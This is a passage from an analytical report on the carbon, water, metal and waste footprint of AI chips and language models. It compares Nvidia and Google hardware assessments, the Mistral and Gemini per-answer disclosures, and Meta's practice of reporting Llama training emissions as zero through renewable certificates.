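| H100, Nvidia | 164 | Share of the baseboard, up to the factory gate |
| B200, Nvidia | 284 | Share of the baseboard, up to the factory gate |
| TPU v4, Schneider and colleagues | 366 | Share of the TPU boards, and delivery |
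| TPU v4, Schneider and colleagues | 576 | The same, with the host server |
| TPU v5p, Schneider and colleagues | 884 | Share of the TPU boards and host server, and delivery |

Nvidia counts emissions only up to the factory gate, so its figures leave out air freight, which makes up 17 per cent of Google's total for making and delivering a v5e machine. They also leave out the host server. The Green500 assessment of a whole H100 cluster was about 1,200 kg per GPU, seven times Nvidia's figure for the board.

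Google's figure for the TPU v4 is 2.6 times the figure for the A100, even though the two chips come from the same generation of chip technology and the TPU has a smaller processor and less memory. Differences in what the figures cover, such as shipping and the rest of the board, account for only part of the gap. The choice of database probably accounts for much of the remainder, since Google used imec's model and Falk's team found that this choice has a large effect.

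Nvidia also publishes an embodied figure per operation, which fell by 24 per cent, from 0.66 g per exaFLOP for the H100 board to 0.50 g for the B200. Google's figures are 38 to 114 g per exaFLOP. The companies divide by different things, so this roughly hundredfold gap doesn't show that Nvidia's hardware is that much cleaner to make. Nvidia's figures can be reproduced by assuming that each board runs non-stop at its advertised peak for about four years, and that peak assumes data with many zeros that the chip can skip. Google divides by the operations its chips actually performed, which work out at 10 to 22 per cent of peak. The 24 per cent improvement is still meaningful, because Nvidia applied the same method to both boards.

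### When an early replacement pays back

A laboratory might consider replacing working TPU v5e chips with v6e chips to do the same amount of computing. The carbon from making the old chips and the building has already been emitted, so only the carbon from making and delivering the new machines counts. That comes to 583 kg for each v6e, including its share of the server.

In Google's fleet the v5e used 2.16 kWh per exaFLOP and the v6e 0.86. One v6e does about 3,050 exaFLOPs a year, the work of nearly five v5e chips. That work takes 2,620 kWh on the new chip and 6,590 kWh on the old ones, so the replacement saves 3,970 kWh a year. How soon this repays the 583 kg depends on the grid, and the total gain depends on how long the new chip stays in service:

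| Grid (g CO2e per kWh) | Saved each year (kg) | Time to pay back | Net saving after 3 years (kg) | Net saving after 6 years (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 (Google's 2023 average) | 1,450 | 5 months | 3,770 | 8,120 |
| 57 (France, in the BLOOM study) | 226 | 2.6 years | 95 | 770 |
| 31 (Google's cleanest regions) | 123 | 4.7 years | −210 | 150 |
| 21.7 (France, in the Lucie study) | 86 | 6.8 years | −325 | −70 |

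A new chip that lasts six years saves more carbon in use than its manufacture emitted on any grid with a carbon intensity above about 25 g per kilowatt-hour. If the laboratory replaces it after three years, the threshold rises to 49 g. Early replacement therefore cuts total emissions on most of the world's grids, as long as the amount of computing stays the same.

The result depends heavily on the assumed electricity saving. In the less favourable of Google's two test jobs, the v6e used only 26 per cent less electricity than the v5e, not 60 per cent less. With that saving, and machines that are always busy, the payback time is about 15 months at 366 g and nearly eight years at 57 g, so replacement makes sense on an average grid but not on a clean one.

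The calculation also assumes that the old chips stop running. Jean Zay's operators move old machines to lighter work, and many cloud companies rent theirs out at lower prices. If the old chips stay in use, the electricity saving disappears. Replacing the chips one for one also raises electricity use, because a v6e draws 86 per cent more power than a v5e. The laboratory's footprint grows, although it gets almost five times the computing.

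### Renewal and the shift towards manufacture

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, by the French researchers Clément Morand, Aurélie Névéol and Anne-Laure Ligozat, makes a similar argument. They studied 234 models whose GPU-hours they could work out, all from Epoch AI's database of notable AI systems. For about half, developers had published the number of cards and the length of training. For the rest, they divided the reported computation by 27 per cent of the card's peak speed, a ratio they took from the better-documented models. They then estimated the carbon emitted and metals used in making the hardware, along with the electricity used in training.

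Between 2013 and 2025, the cards became much more efficient, yet the energy used for training and the number of cards per model both grew exponentially. Making each new card also emitted more carbon and used more metal. The study argues that replacing cards frequently therefore lowers impacts during use but raises them in mining and manufacture, which it calls impact shifting. Hardware accounts for between 12 and 58 per cent of the carbon from training a model, with a median of 23 per cent (the study's text says around a third), and for practically all of the metal depletion.

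The argument holds for metals however the electricity is generated, because saving electricity can offset the carbon from manufacturing but not the copper or gold used. Replacing a working machine early therefore always uses more metal than keeping it. The study doesn't calculate how chip lifetimes affect total carbon, and the example above suggests that the shift usually lowers it when the workload stays constant. The study's trend lines show efficiency and energy use rising together, but they cannot show that one caused the other, since money and competition would have pushed developers towards larger models anyway.

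Google and Nvidia can reply that embodied carbon per operation fell from 103 to 38 g between Google's v5e and v6e, and by 24 per cent between Nvidia's boards. This is a good reason to buy a new chip rather than another old one when a laboratory needs more capacity, but a weaker reason to scrap an old chip that still works, because the emissions from making it have already occurred.

Operators can also cut emissions without replacing chips. Huang and Patterson report that emissions per operation on the v5e fell by 43 per cent in 15 months, as Google raised the chips' average utilisation by 72 per cent and moved more work to 8-bit arithmetic. Over the same period, the v6e's advantage over the v5e shrank from about 2.6 times to 1.8 times, which weakens the case for replacing the older chip.

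How long chips last is uncertain. Google assumes six years, while Falk's team assumes three, based on failure rates in large clusters. Cutting the life of a TPU v5p from six years to three would raise its embodied share from 9 to 15 per cent by the location-based method, and from 20 to 32 per cent by the market-based one. Falk and colleagues found that a one-year life would roughly triple the cancer toxicity per training run, while a four-year life would cut it by a quarter. They also point out that keeping a GPU busy spreads the impact of making it over more work, but the constant heat wears it out sooner.

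Developers who agree on a chip's lifetime can still disagree about who is responsible for its embodied carbon. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, assign carbon to each job in proportion to the time it occupies the hardware, and they describe the choice between attribution methods as an open research problem. Their method counts every hour equally, so a laboratory that buys the newest chips for a training run and passes them on after two years would be assigned a third of their embodied carbon if they last six, even though its demand was the reason for making them. Assigning more of the carbon to the early years, as accountants do with a car's depreciation, would move part of the footprint from serving users to research.

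### Water, waste and what leaves the accounts

Fabs rinse wafers with very pure water after many manufacturing steps, but the amount per chip is small compared with the water that power plants consume while the chip runs. At the American average of 3.142 litres per kilowatt-hour, an A100 drawing 400 watts for three years accounts for about 33,000 litres. Making one large processor takes about 100 litres, according to the estimate in the OLMo account. Falk and colleagues likewise find that use accounts for 86 per cent of GPT-4's water impact.

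This water use matters more than its volume suggests because many fabs are in regions with regular droughts. Falk and colleagues cite a 2023 NPR report on Taiwanese farmers competing with chip factories for water. Chip buyers would struggle to find this water use in a company report. Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them, so the 451,297 cubic metres of water it withdrew in its 2026 financial year covers its own sites but not the fabs that make its products.

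The waste figures have the same gap. Nvidia (2026) reports 5,257 tonnes of waste in that year and says it kept 83 per cent out of landfill, but these figures cover only its own operations, not the GPUs its customers throw away. Its product footprints also exclude disposal. A B200 board weighs 32 kg and an H100 board 24 kg, so 100,000 H100s leave about 300 tonnes of baseboards, not counting servers and racks. Chips that last three years produce twice as much waste per year as chips that last six.

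Little is known about what happens to discarded hardware. In the A100 assessment, disposal causes about 35 per cent of the freshwater toxicity, nearly as much as manufacture. Falk and colleagues consider that an underestimate because their databases cover only legal treatment, while informal recyclers handle much of the world's electronic waste. Google's study assumes that its own retired machines go to reuse and metal recovery. Recyclers can sort bulk aluminium, steel and copper, and extract gold, silver, palladium and platinum from shredded circuit boards. Most of the embodied carbon comes from making the circuits, however, and recycling doesn't recover it. Google estimates that the recovered metal could offset at most 4 per cent of the embodied carbon, and it leaves this credit out of its totals.

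### Ten million tonnes from Nvidia's suppliers

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips, so its corporate accounts give some idea of the whole sector's manufacturing emissions. Its upstream Scope 3 emissions, which cover sources such as purchases, equipment and freight, rose from 3.6 million tonnes in the financial year that ended in January 2024 to 6.9 million a year later and 10.7 million in the year to January 2026. Purchased goods and services account for 9.3 million tonnes of the latest figure. Generating the electricity for Nvidia's own offices, laboratories and data centres emitted about 0.3 million tonnes by the location-based method. Generating 29 TWh of electricity at Google's average of 366 g per kilowatt-hour would emit 10.7 million tonnes, and American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024.

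This total is an imperfect guide to AI's footprint because Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games and networking equipment, and because the total excludes chips from Google and other designers. Adding up company reports wouldn't give a sector total either, because the same tonne is counted under Scope 1 or 2 by the fab, under Scope 3 by Nvidia and again under Scope 3 by the cloud company that buys the server.

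The product footprints imply a total much lower than 9.3 million tonnes, which would equal the footprint of 33 million B200s at 284 kg each. If Nvidia had sold that many, its revenue of about $215 billion that year would mean a price of about $6,500 per chip, far below what a B200 costs. The rest must come from complete servers, switches, other products and services, or from the way Nvidia estimates emissions. Until recently, it multiplied its spending by industry averages. For the latest year it used suppliers' own data for important components, so part of the change between years may come from the method.

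Greenpeace East Asia's *NVIDIA's FY2026 sustainability report reveals Scope 3 emissions have nearly tripled* compares the total with Lebanon's annual emissions and criticises Nvidia for leaving the problem to suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. By Greenpeace's count, only 24 per cent of the electricity used by Nvidia's top 20 manufacturing suppliers in East Asia is renewable. Greenpeace wants Nvidia to extend its own 100 per cent renewable target to these suppliers by 2030. If TSMC's emissions split is typical, clean electricity could remove about half of a fab's emissions, leaving those from process gases and materials.

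Nvidia's Scope 3 climate target covers emissions from the electricity its GPUs use after sale, but not from their manufacture. It aims to cut those emissions by 75 per cent per unit of computing speed by its 2030 financial year, against a 2023 baseline. Because the target applies to each unit of speed, total emissions can rise while Nvidia meets it. The 10.7 million tonnes also excludes emissions from the use of sold chips.

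Nvidia's sales rose about 3.5-fold in two years, while its supply-chain emissions nearly tripled. Sales are a poor measure of computing, though, and prices also rose. Corporate accounts also overstate manufacturing's share of emissions while a company is expanding, because the GHG Protocol requires buyers to report all of a machine's embodied carbon in the year of purchase, whereas an LCA spreads it over the machine's life. Schneider and colleagues use this difference to explain why hardware manufacturing made up about 32 per cent of Google's reported emissions in 2023 but only about a quarter of a TPU's lifetime emissions.

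## Mistral Large 2 and Gemini: two company accounts compared

Chip assessments don't show how much hardware a particular model needed. In July 2025 the French company Mistral AI published a footprint for its language model Mistral Large 2, and in August Google published one for typical requests to its Gemini assistant. By these accounts, one answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, consumes 45 ml of water and a typical Gemini request 0.26 ml. Different definitions explain part of the gap, and Google's account leaves out research compute.

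### Mistral's life cycle assessment

Mistral hired Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, which worked with ADEME, the government's ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, audited the study. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) is a news release with these results for the model, which has 123 billion parameters:

| Impact | Large 2, training and 18 months of use | One 400-token answer |
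|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tCO2e | 1.14 g |
| Water consumption | 281 million litres | 45 ml |
| Depletion of metals and minerals | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |

Antimony equivalents put all metals and minerals on one scale, based on how fast people extract each one and how much is left. The 660 kg is therefore a score rather than a weight of metal. By Mistral's conversion, extracting about 280 kg of gold would give the same score.

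The assessment covers electricity for processors and cooling, the manufacture of servers, and data centres, but not users' phones and computers. It counts electricity by the location-based method. Carbone 4 reports in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that electricity is the main source of emissions and that manufacturing accounts for a significant part of the rest. Carbone 4 had to approximate the GPU figures because chip companies had published too little data. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* has since supplied some of the missing data.

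For each kilogram of CO2e emitted, the whole model consumed 14 litres of water and 32 mg of antimony equivalent, while an answer consumes 39 litres and 140 mg. Mistral probably trained the model on dirtier electricity than it uses for Le Chat, since cleaner electricity reduces carbon but not metal use. At the answers' ratio of carbon to water, the whole model would have emitted about 7,000 tonnes of CO2e.

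Mistral also concluded that impacts grow roughly in proportion to a model's size. *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, describes tests that qualify this conclusion. Government engineers ran 22 open models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Size had the most influence on electricity use, but some large models used no more than smaller ones, and mixture-of-experts models used 45 per cent less on average than conventional models of the same size.

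### Google's median prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) logged power at the power supplies of Google's own machines running the Gemini app, including those for the supporting models that route and rank prompts. They added the building's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the host processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges and failures 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02.

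Google's market-based rate for 2024 was 94 g of CO2e per kWh, which gives 0.023 g for the electricity. Making the hardware adds 0.010 g, for a total that Google rounds to 0.03 g. The water figure covers only cooling at the data centres, calculated at 1.15 litres per kWh of electricity the computers use.

Google's "median" is the average energy per prompt of a single model. Elsworth and colleagues calculate this average for each model behind the app, rank the models by it, and report the average of the model that serves the prompt halfway along the ranking. The result can differ from the median of individual prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 55 per cent of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and a large one answers the rest at 3 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, while the average over all prompts is about 1.5 Wh. If the small model's share drops to 45 per cent, the median rises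 to 3 Wh, but the average rises only to about 1.7 Wh.

Google chose the median because a few long prompts or little-used models can distort an average. The median is a reasonable way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total.

### What each account counts

| | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One 400-token answer | Median text prompt, length unpublished |
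| Energy | Unpublished | 0.24 Wh |
| Carbon | 1.14 g | 0.03 g |
| Water | 45 ml | 0.26 ml |
| Training | In the model's total, not in the answer | Left out |
| Making the hardware | Carbon, water and metals | Carbon only |
| Power-plant water | Presumably counted, as an upstream impact | Left out |
| Carbon accounting | Location-based | Market-based |
| Idle machines | Not stated | Counted |
| Outside review | Two consultancies | None before publication |

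Google's figures can mostly be converted to Mistral's definitions. At Google's location-based rate of 345 g per kWh, the electricity for a prompt emits 0.083 g, which brings total emissions to 0.093 g. Power plants consuming water at the American average of 3.142 litres per kWh would add 0.75 ml, for a total of about 1 ml.

| | Carbon (g) | Water (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, as published | 0.033 | 0.26 |
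| Google, converted | 0.093 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 1.14 | 45 |
| Gap as published | 35 times | 170 times |
| Gap after conversion | 12 times | 45 times |

Definitions therefore account for a factor of about three in carbon and four in water. The water result depends on how much water power plants are assumed to use per kWh, and the Berkeley group's 4.35 litres would give 1.3 ml. Figures in Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) allow a much higher estimate. Meta is the only one of the four largest operators to report the water used to generate its electricity. Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam calculated that this was about 24 times what Meta's data centres used on site. Applying that ratio to Google gives 6.5 ml, still a seventh of Mistral's figure. But power plants would have to use 26 litres per kWh, close to what the UN institute found for Brazil. Meta's ratio is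 probably high because its data centres evaporate little water, so it is a poor guide to Google's.

### Why a large gap remains

Mistral published no energy figure, but its water figure allows a rough estimate of electricity use. At the American water-use rates applied to GPT-3, 45 ml corresponds to about 12 Wh. At 21 litres per kWh, roughly the UN institute's figure for Sweden with its many dams, it corresponds to about 2 Wh. On these estimates, an answer from Le Chat would use about 9 to 50 times as much electricity as Google's median prompt.

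Timing could explain much of this. Mistral's data run to January 2025, and Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and carbon 44-fold. Those reductions imply that the median prompt of May 2024 used about 8 Wh and emitted about 1.4 g, more than Mistral's answer even after credit for Google's clean-energy purchases. Google attributes a 23-fold energy reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Because of how it calculates the median, some of the improvement may reflect the typical prompt going to a smaller model.

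Companies with more traffic can also process more prompts together, which spreads a machine's energy use over more answers. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold difference in energy per prompt between two benchmark results for the same 70-billion-parameter model. Some benchmarks run prompts one at a time, which leaves much of the chip's capacity unused. Mistral has far fewer users than Google, so its machines may process fewer prompts at once. Answer length probably matters too, but Google hasn't published the length of its median prompt or response.

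### Criticisms and replies

Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops* reports objections from de Vries-Gao and from Shaolei Ren, whose GPT-3 estimate Google cites. Both say Google should also have published a location-based carbon figure. Ren accuses Google of "hiding the critical information" by leaving out power-plant water, and objects to its comparison with his work. Google compared its 0.26 ml with the 50 ml from the GPT-3 study and described the difference as orders of magnitude, but the 50 ml included power-plant water. When the definitions match, Google's figures are still lower than the GPT-3 estimate at American average rates, by about 8 times on-site and 17 times in total.

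Google spokesperson Mara Harris said that the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review, but Google declined to answer Calma's other questions on the record. Masley defends Google more fully in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, complaining that the article never puts a number on the missing water. At the American average, that water comes to about 0.75 ml per prompt, three times what Google reported, so leaving it out matters when comparing companies. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to use Gemini, since at 1 ml each it would take 1.6 million prompts to match the water that an average American's way of life consumes in a day.

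Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, told Axios that holding the companies responsible for power-plant water is "probably not totally fair", though he considers it a legitimate question.

The lack of totals is harder to defend. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025), by Sasha Luccioni and Theo Alves da Costa, grades Mistral B, Google B− and OpenAI D. OpenAI's grade is for Sam Altman's unexplained figure of 0.34 Wh per query. Luccioni and Alves da Costa object that all three companies published figures per query without the number of queries, so readers can't calculate the totals. Google's reported emissions have risen by at least 51 per cent since 2019, even though the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a single year.

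Mistral drew milder criticism, mostly about what it withheld. Arcep points out that the company published only a news release, so outsiders can't check the main assumptions. In *Mistral’s new “environmental audit” shows how much AI is hurting the planet*, Luccioni, who led the BLOOM study, calls the assessment a great first step but wants more detail on the method and the total energy use. Mistral had described the study as a first approximation and promised to update it and put the results in ADEME's public database. The database entry would answer Arcep's objection only if it included the assumptions.

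### What they reveal about research compute

Google's account excludes the compute used for Gemini's experiments, failed runs and final training. Elsworth and colleagues leave training to future work, and the 0.010 g for hardware covers only the time the machines spend serving prompts.

Mistral's total includes training, but published descriptions disagree about its share. According to Hugging Face, the company said that training caused 95 per cent of the model's emissions. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributes 85.5 per cent of the emissions and 91 per cent of the water to training. The Decoder's figures more likely cover training and answering together, with hardware and buildings making up most of the rest. If answers caused 5 per cent of the emissions, there were about 900 million of them. At 45 ml each, they would have consumed 14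 per cent of the water, so training alone could not have taken 91 per cent.

Training emitted about 19,400 tonnes, or 95 per cent of the total. That adds about 22 g to each of 900 million answers, some 19 times the 1.14 g Mistral gives for producing one. Training's share falls as people use the model more, but emissions from use would match those from training only after about 17 billion answers.

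Mistral also doesn't make clear what it means by training. It describes the period as 18 months of use ending in January 2025, but it released Large 2 only in July 2024. Arcep interprets the 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of an 18-month training phase, which can't be quite right because the total includes use. The period probably begins in mid-2023 and covers development as well as six months of use.

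The size of the total supports this reading. It is 37 times the 552 tonnes that Arcep gives for the electricity used to train GPT-3, a model with more parameters. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, it would account for only 2,000 to 4,500 tonnes. Experiments, failed runs and perhaps earlier models would account for the rest. Mistral recommends that companies publish the absolute impact of training a model, but its own news release gives only the combined total for training and use.

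### Later disclosures and work on a standard

Since then, the largest companies have disclosed more about their data centres than about their models. Axios compared their 2026 reports and found that Microsoft had begun to publish water and power figures for individual sites, while Amazon still didn't publish its electricity use. Arcep found no environmental information for 84 per cent of AI models.

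Laboratories disclose so little that outsiders have made their own estimates. In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm, launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of models that only their owners can measure. It tests open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and infers the closed model's energy use from theirs. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* includes the impact of idle machines and of making hardware and buildings, but not yet water, and covers only the serving of models. By default it assumes gas-fired electricity at 640 g per kWh, nearly seven times Google's market-based rate, so its carbon estimates aren't comparable with Google's without adjustment. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) also made their own estimates because of this lack of disclosure, in *Vals Environmental Impacts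 Report*.

Mistral and Google each offered their method as a model for others, but the methods serve different purposes. Google wants a measure that rewards its engineers for cutting waste, so it concentrates on equipment under its own control, though it also counts the carbon its suppliers emit in making the hardware. Mistral wants to let buyers compare models, which requires counting the whole supply chain. It followed a framework for "frugal AI" that AFNOR, the French standards body, published in 2024. The assessment of the French model Lucie used the same framework and gave enough detail for readers to recalculate its results, so Mistral chose to publish less detail than the method allowed.

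Several international bodies are working on standards. The International Telecommunication Union has published Recommendation L.1801, a method for comparing an AI system with another AI system or with an alternative that doesn't use AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE have their own projects. Around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than 30 organisations agreed a roadmap for coordinating such work. In October 2025 the European Commission announced that it would ask European standards bodies for common ways to report the energy use of AI models.

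Existing frameworks can still leave out much of the footprint. The review *From Cradle to Cloud* points out that the OECD's description of an AI system's life cycle omits hardware manufacturing, and that an ISO standard for AI life cycles lists the stages without specifying what to measure at each. A developer could therefore follow the ISO standard without publishing a figure for experiments.

In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. According to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), he asked major AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. In a speech recorded in United Nations' *London / Guterres Climate and Energy*, he said, "It is time to come clean." Amazon's sustainability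 chief, Kara Hurst, told Axios that the company would love to see a single standard, although de Vries-Gao ranks Amazon last of the four largest operators for transparency. Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-founded Sustainable AI Group, doubts that regulators will act soon and expects the pressure to come from the companies' business customers.

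## Llama: how training emissions were reported as zero

Mistral calculated the emissions from its model's electricity use at the local grid's emission rate, while Google's figure for Gemini credits the company's clean-power purchases. Meta has published both kinds of figure for Llama, a family of language models that anyone can download. For Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, training emissions were 11,390 tCO2e by the first method and zero by the second.

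### From "offset" to zero

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) estimated pretraining emissions at 539 tonnes and wrote that Meta's sustainability programme had directly offset all of them. Meta used the same wording for 2,290 tonnes of emissions in the Llama 3 model card, the fact sheet released with the model.

Meta dropped the word "offset" in the Llama 3.1 card, which NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. The company reports location-based emissions of 11,390 tonnes but market-based emissions of zero, on the grounds that it has kept its operations at net zero and matched all its electricity with renewable energy since 2020. It gives the same reasoning in the Llama 4 card, which ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure* quotes.

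| Models | GPU-hours counted (millions) | Emissions before purchases (tCO2e) | After purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 3.3 | 539 | "100%" offset |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 7.7 | 2,290 | "100%" offset |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 39.3 | 11,390 | 0, market-based |
| Llama 3.3 (2024) | 7.0 | 2,040 | 0, market-based |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 7.4 | 1,999 | 0, market-based |

Meta estimated the emissions before purchases from GPU-hours and the chips' rated power. Touvron and colleagues write that their calculation leaves out network equipment, the rest of the server, cooling and the manufacture of the hardware. But adding 10 per cent for overhead and assuming 0.385 kg of CO2e per kWh reproduces their four figures for Llama 2 to within a hundredth of a tonne, so the table seems to include some cooling. The 0.385 is the American average that Meta used for the first LLaMA. A location-based figure should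 use the grid where the computers ran, so the 539 tonnes is a national-average estimate.

The largest omission from the electricity figure is probably the power used by the rest of the server. Llama 3.1's emissions total implies about 0.75 kWh per GPU-hour at the same American average carbon intensity, while the metered H100 machines at Jean Zay used about 0.9 kWh, including cooling and storage. At that rate, Llama 3.1's emissions would be about 13,600 tonnes.

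The cards also leave out most research compute, which Meta had been more open about with the first generation. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) put the final training runs of four models at 300 tonnes in total, but estimated that developing them had emitted 1,015 tonnes. If the same ratio held for Llama 2, developing it would have emitted about 1,800 tonnes, compared with the 539 reported. The reported figure does include 154 tonnes for a 34-billion-parameter model that Meta held back for more safety testing.

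Meta's emissions figures for Llama 3 cover only pretraining, not fine-tuning and evaluation, which Meta did partly on other companies' cloud machines. The Llama 3.3 card on NVIDIA's site gives the same GPU-hours and emissions as the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Either the work on the new version was too small to change the rounded figures, or Meta did not count it.

Total emissions fell by more than 80 per cent from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4, almost entirely because Meta counted fewer GPU-hours. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which reproduces the model card's figures, lists 1,354 tonnes for Scout and 645 for Maverick. Meta had also been training a much larger model, Behemoth, which helped teach the smaller ones, according to Meta's launch announcement. The total excludes Behemoth's GPU-hours, so the fall is weak evidence that Meta's training as a whole became cleaner.

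The method is difficult to check. Hugging Face user mrchrisadams (2024), in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, followed the Llama 3.1 card's link and found a paper about Google's emissions. ConductAtlas lists the same paper as the method for the Llama 4 card, in a version it captured in July 2026.

### How a purchase removes 11,390 tonnes

At the average carbon intensity of the US grid, 11,390 tonnes corresponds to about 29,600 MWh. Certificates for that much wind and solar power reduce the market-based total to zero. A run that used ten times as much electricity would also total zero if Meta held ten times as many certificates, so readers can't use the market-based figure to tell an efficient run from a wasteful one.

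At an assumed price of $3 each, 29,600 unbundled certificates would cost about $89,000, or less than $8 for every tonne removed from the reported total. The alternative is a power purchase agreement. In the common "virtual" kind, the company promises a developer a fixed price per megawatt-hour for ten years or more, the developer sells the electricity on the local market, and one pays the other the difference between the fixed price and the market price. The company receives the certificates, and the developer gets a predictable income to borrow against.

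A company can report zero emissions by buying renewable power under long-term contracts or by buying certificates alone, even if, as in an example from OneStop ESG, the certificates date from June and the electricity use from December. Meta is one of the largest corporate buyers of renewable power under long-term contracts, but it does not say in the model cards how much of the zero comes from contracts and how much from certificates alone.

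Meta's reasoning also mixes renewable matching with a "net zero" claim. Only the matching can bring market-based emissions to zero, because companies may not subtract the carbon credits behind a "net zero" claim from Scope 2. The earlier use of "offset" blurred the same distinction. Touvron and colleagues cite Meta's 2021 sustainability report for the offsetting, so they were probably describing the company's general programme rather than credits bought for Llama 2.

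The zero covers only purchased electricity. At 13 to 23 g per GPU-hour, the rates in the OLMo and Green500 assessments, Llama 3.1's share of the emissions from manufacturing its hardware is 500 to 900 tonnes. That is small compared with the 11,390 tonnes from electricity, but it is all that remains once the electricity counts as zero, and renewable certificates cannot reduce it.

Meta adds that others will not have to incur these emissions because it releases the models openly. The amount of emissions avoided depends on how many laboratories would otherwise have trained something similar, and some surely would have. This is a reason to think the training emissions were worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce them. The argument also leaves out the electricity that downloaders use to run the models.

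### Researchers disagree about subtracting

The practice predates Llama. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste et al., 2019) introduced an online calculator that many researchers have since used. Users enter their chip type, hours, cloud provider and region. The calculator multiplies the chip's rated power by the hours and the grid's carbon intensity, then estimates how much of the result the provider has offset. The paper still advised researchers to choose their region carefully, because a provider that calls itself carbon neutral may run data centres on very dirty grids.

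*Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein, 2023) reports 683.34 kg of emissions from testing a new training algorithm, of which 17.14 kg were "directly offset". Those 17.14 kg came from 1,020 hours on Google Cloud, which the provider had offset in full. The other 666.2 kg came from about 10,600 hours on a private machine, none of which was offset.

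The private machine produced most of the emissions because the researchers ran it for about ten times as long, on a chip rated at 250 watts instead of 70. But whether the emissions counted as offset depended only on who owned the machine. The two grids were about equally carbon-intensive, at 0.24 and 0.25 kg per kWh, so if De Luca and colleagues had run everything on Google Cloud with the same chips, they could have reported almost the same emissions as fully offset. Their account is also more complete than Meta's in that it covers all 11,658 hours of computing, including the third spent on experiments that did not appear in the paper.

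Other researchers objected to this kind of subtraction from the start. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, argued that renewable electricity is limited, so power spent on training might have heated someone's home instead. Schwartz and colleagues, in *Green AI*, doubted that buying carbon credits is as good as using less energy. They preferred to report the number of arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on where the computer is or what its owner has bought.

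Patterson and colleagues, whose 2021 study supplied the energy figure for GPT-3, published both gross and net emissions. The gross figure uses the grid's average carbon intensity. The net figure credits clean energy only when Google had it on the same regional grid in the same hours. For Switch Transformer, a Google language model, this lowered the total from about 72 tonnes to 59. Google already matched all its annual electricity use with renewable energy, so Meta's later method would have given zero for the same run.

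Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, went further and left purchases out altogether. They multiplied a job's energy use, measured in real time, by the local grid's marginal emission rate, which is the emissions per unit of electricity from the power plants that respond when demand rises. The same run of BERT, an older language model, emitted about 7 kg of CO2 in the cleanest regions they compared and three to four times as much in the dirtiest.

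This grid signal is useful in practice because a researcher can act on it by moving a job to another region or, if the job is short, to another hour. A provider's annual purchases give no such guidance, because they put every region and every hour at zero. However, nobody can observe which plant responded to a particular job, so estimates of marginal rates depend on a model of the grid.

The gross figure seems more useful in a model card than the zero. The company makes the purchases and decides how to spread their benefit over its activities, whereas the electricity was used to train the model. Meta's later cards are an improvement because they give the location-based figure beside the zero, which readers can then ignore. The 2023 and 2024 cards also published the tonnes, but readers could not tell what "offset" referred to.

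### Do certificates add clean power?

Most of the evidence on unbundled certificates suggests that buying them does not reliably lead to new renewable generation, so Meta's zero is probably not a fair summary of its effect on the climate. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with approved climate targets. The companies' reported Scope 2 emissions fell by 31 per cent between 2015 and 2019, but by only 10 per cent when certificates were excluded. Bjørn and colleagues also estimated that 42 per cent of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had promised would not reduce actual emissions if they kept using certificates this way.

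Those numbers measure how much companies rely on certificates. The study does not test whether certificates add new generation, but assumes from earlier research that they rarely do. Part of that research, *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market* (Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein, 2014), simulated investors' decisions and found that certificate sales to voluntary buyers made almost no difference to whether a wind project was worth building.

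Existing wind farms and dams can supply many more certificates than voluntary buyers want, so the price stays low. A developer may expect to earn $30 or more for each megawatt-hour of electricity, so another dollar or two from certificates seldom determines whether a wind farm gets built. Higher certificate prices would weaken this argument, as would a rule restricting buyers to certificates from new plants.

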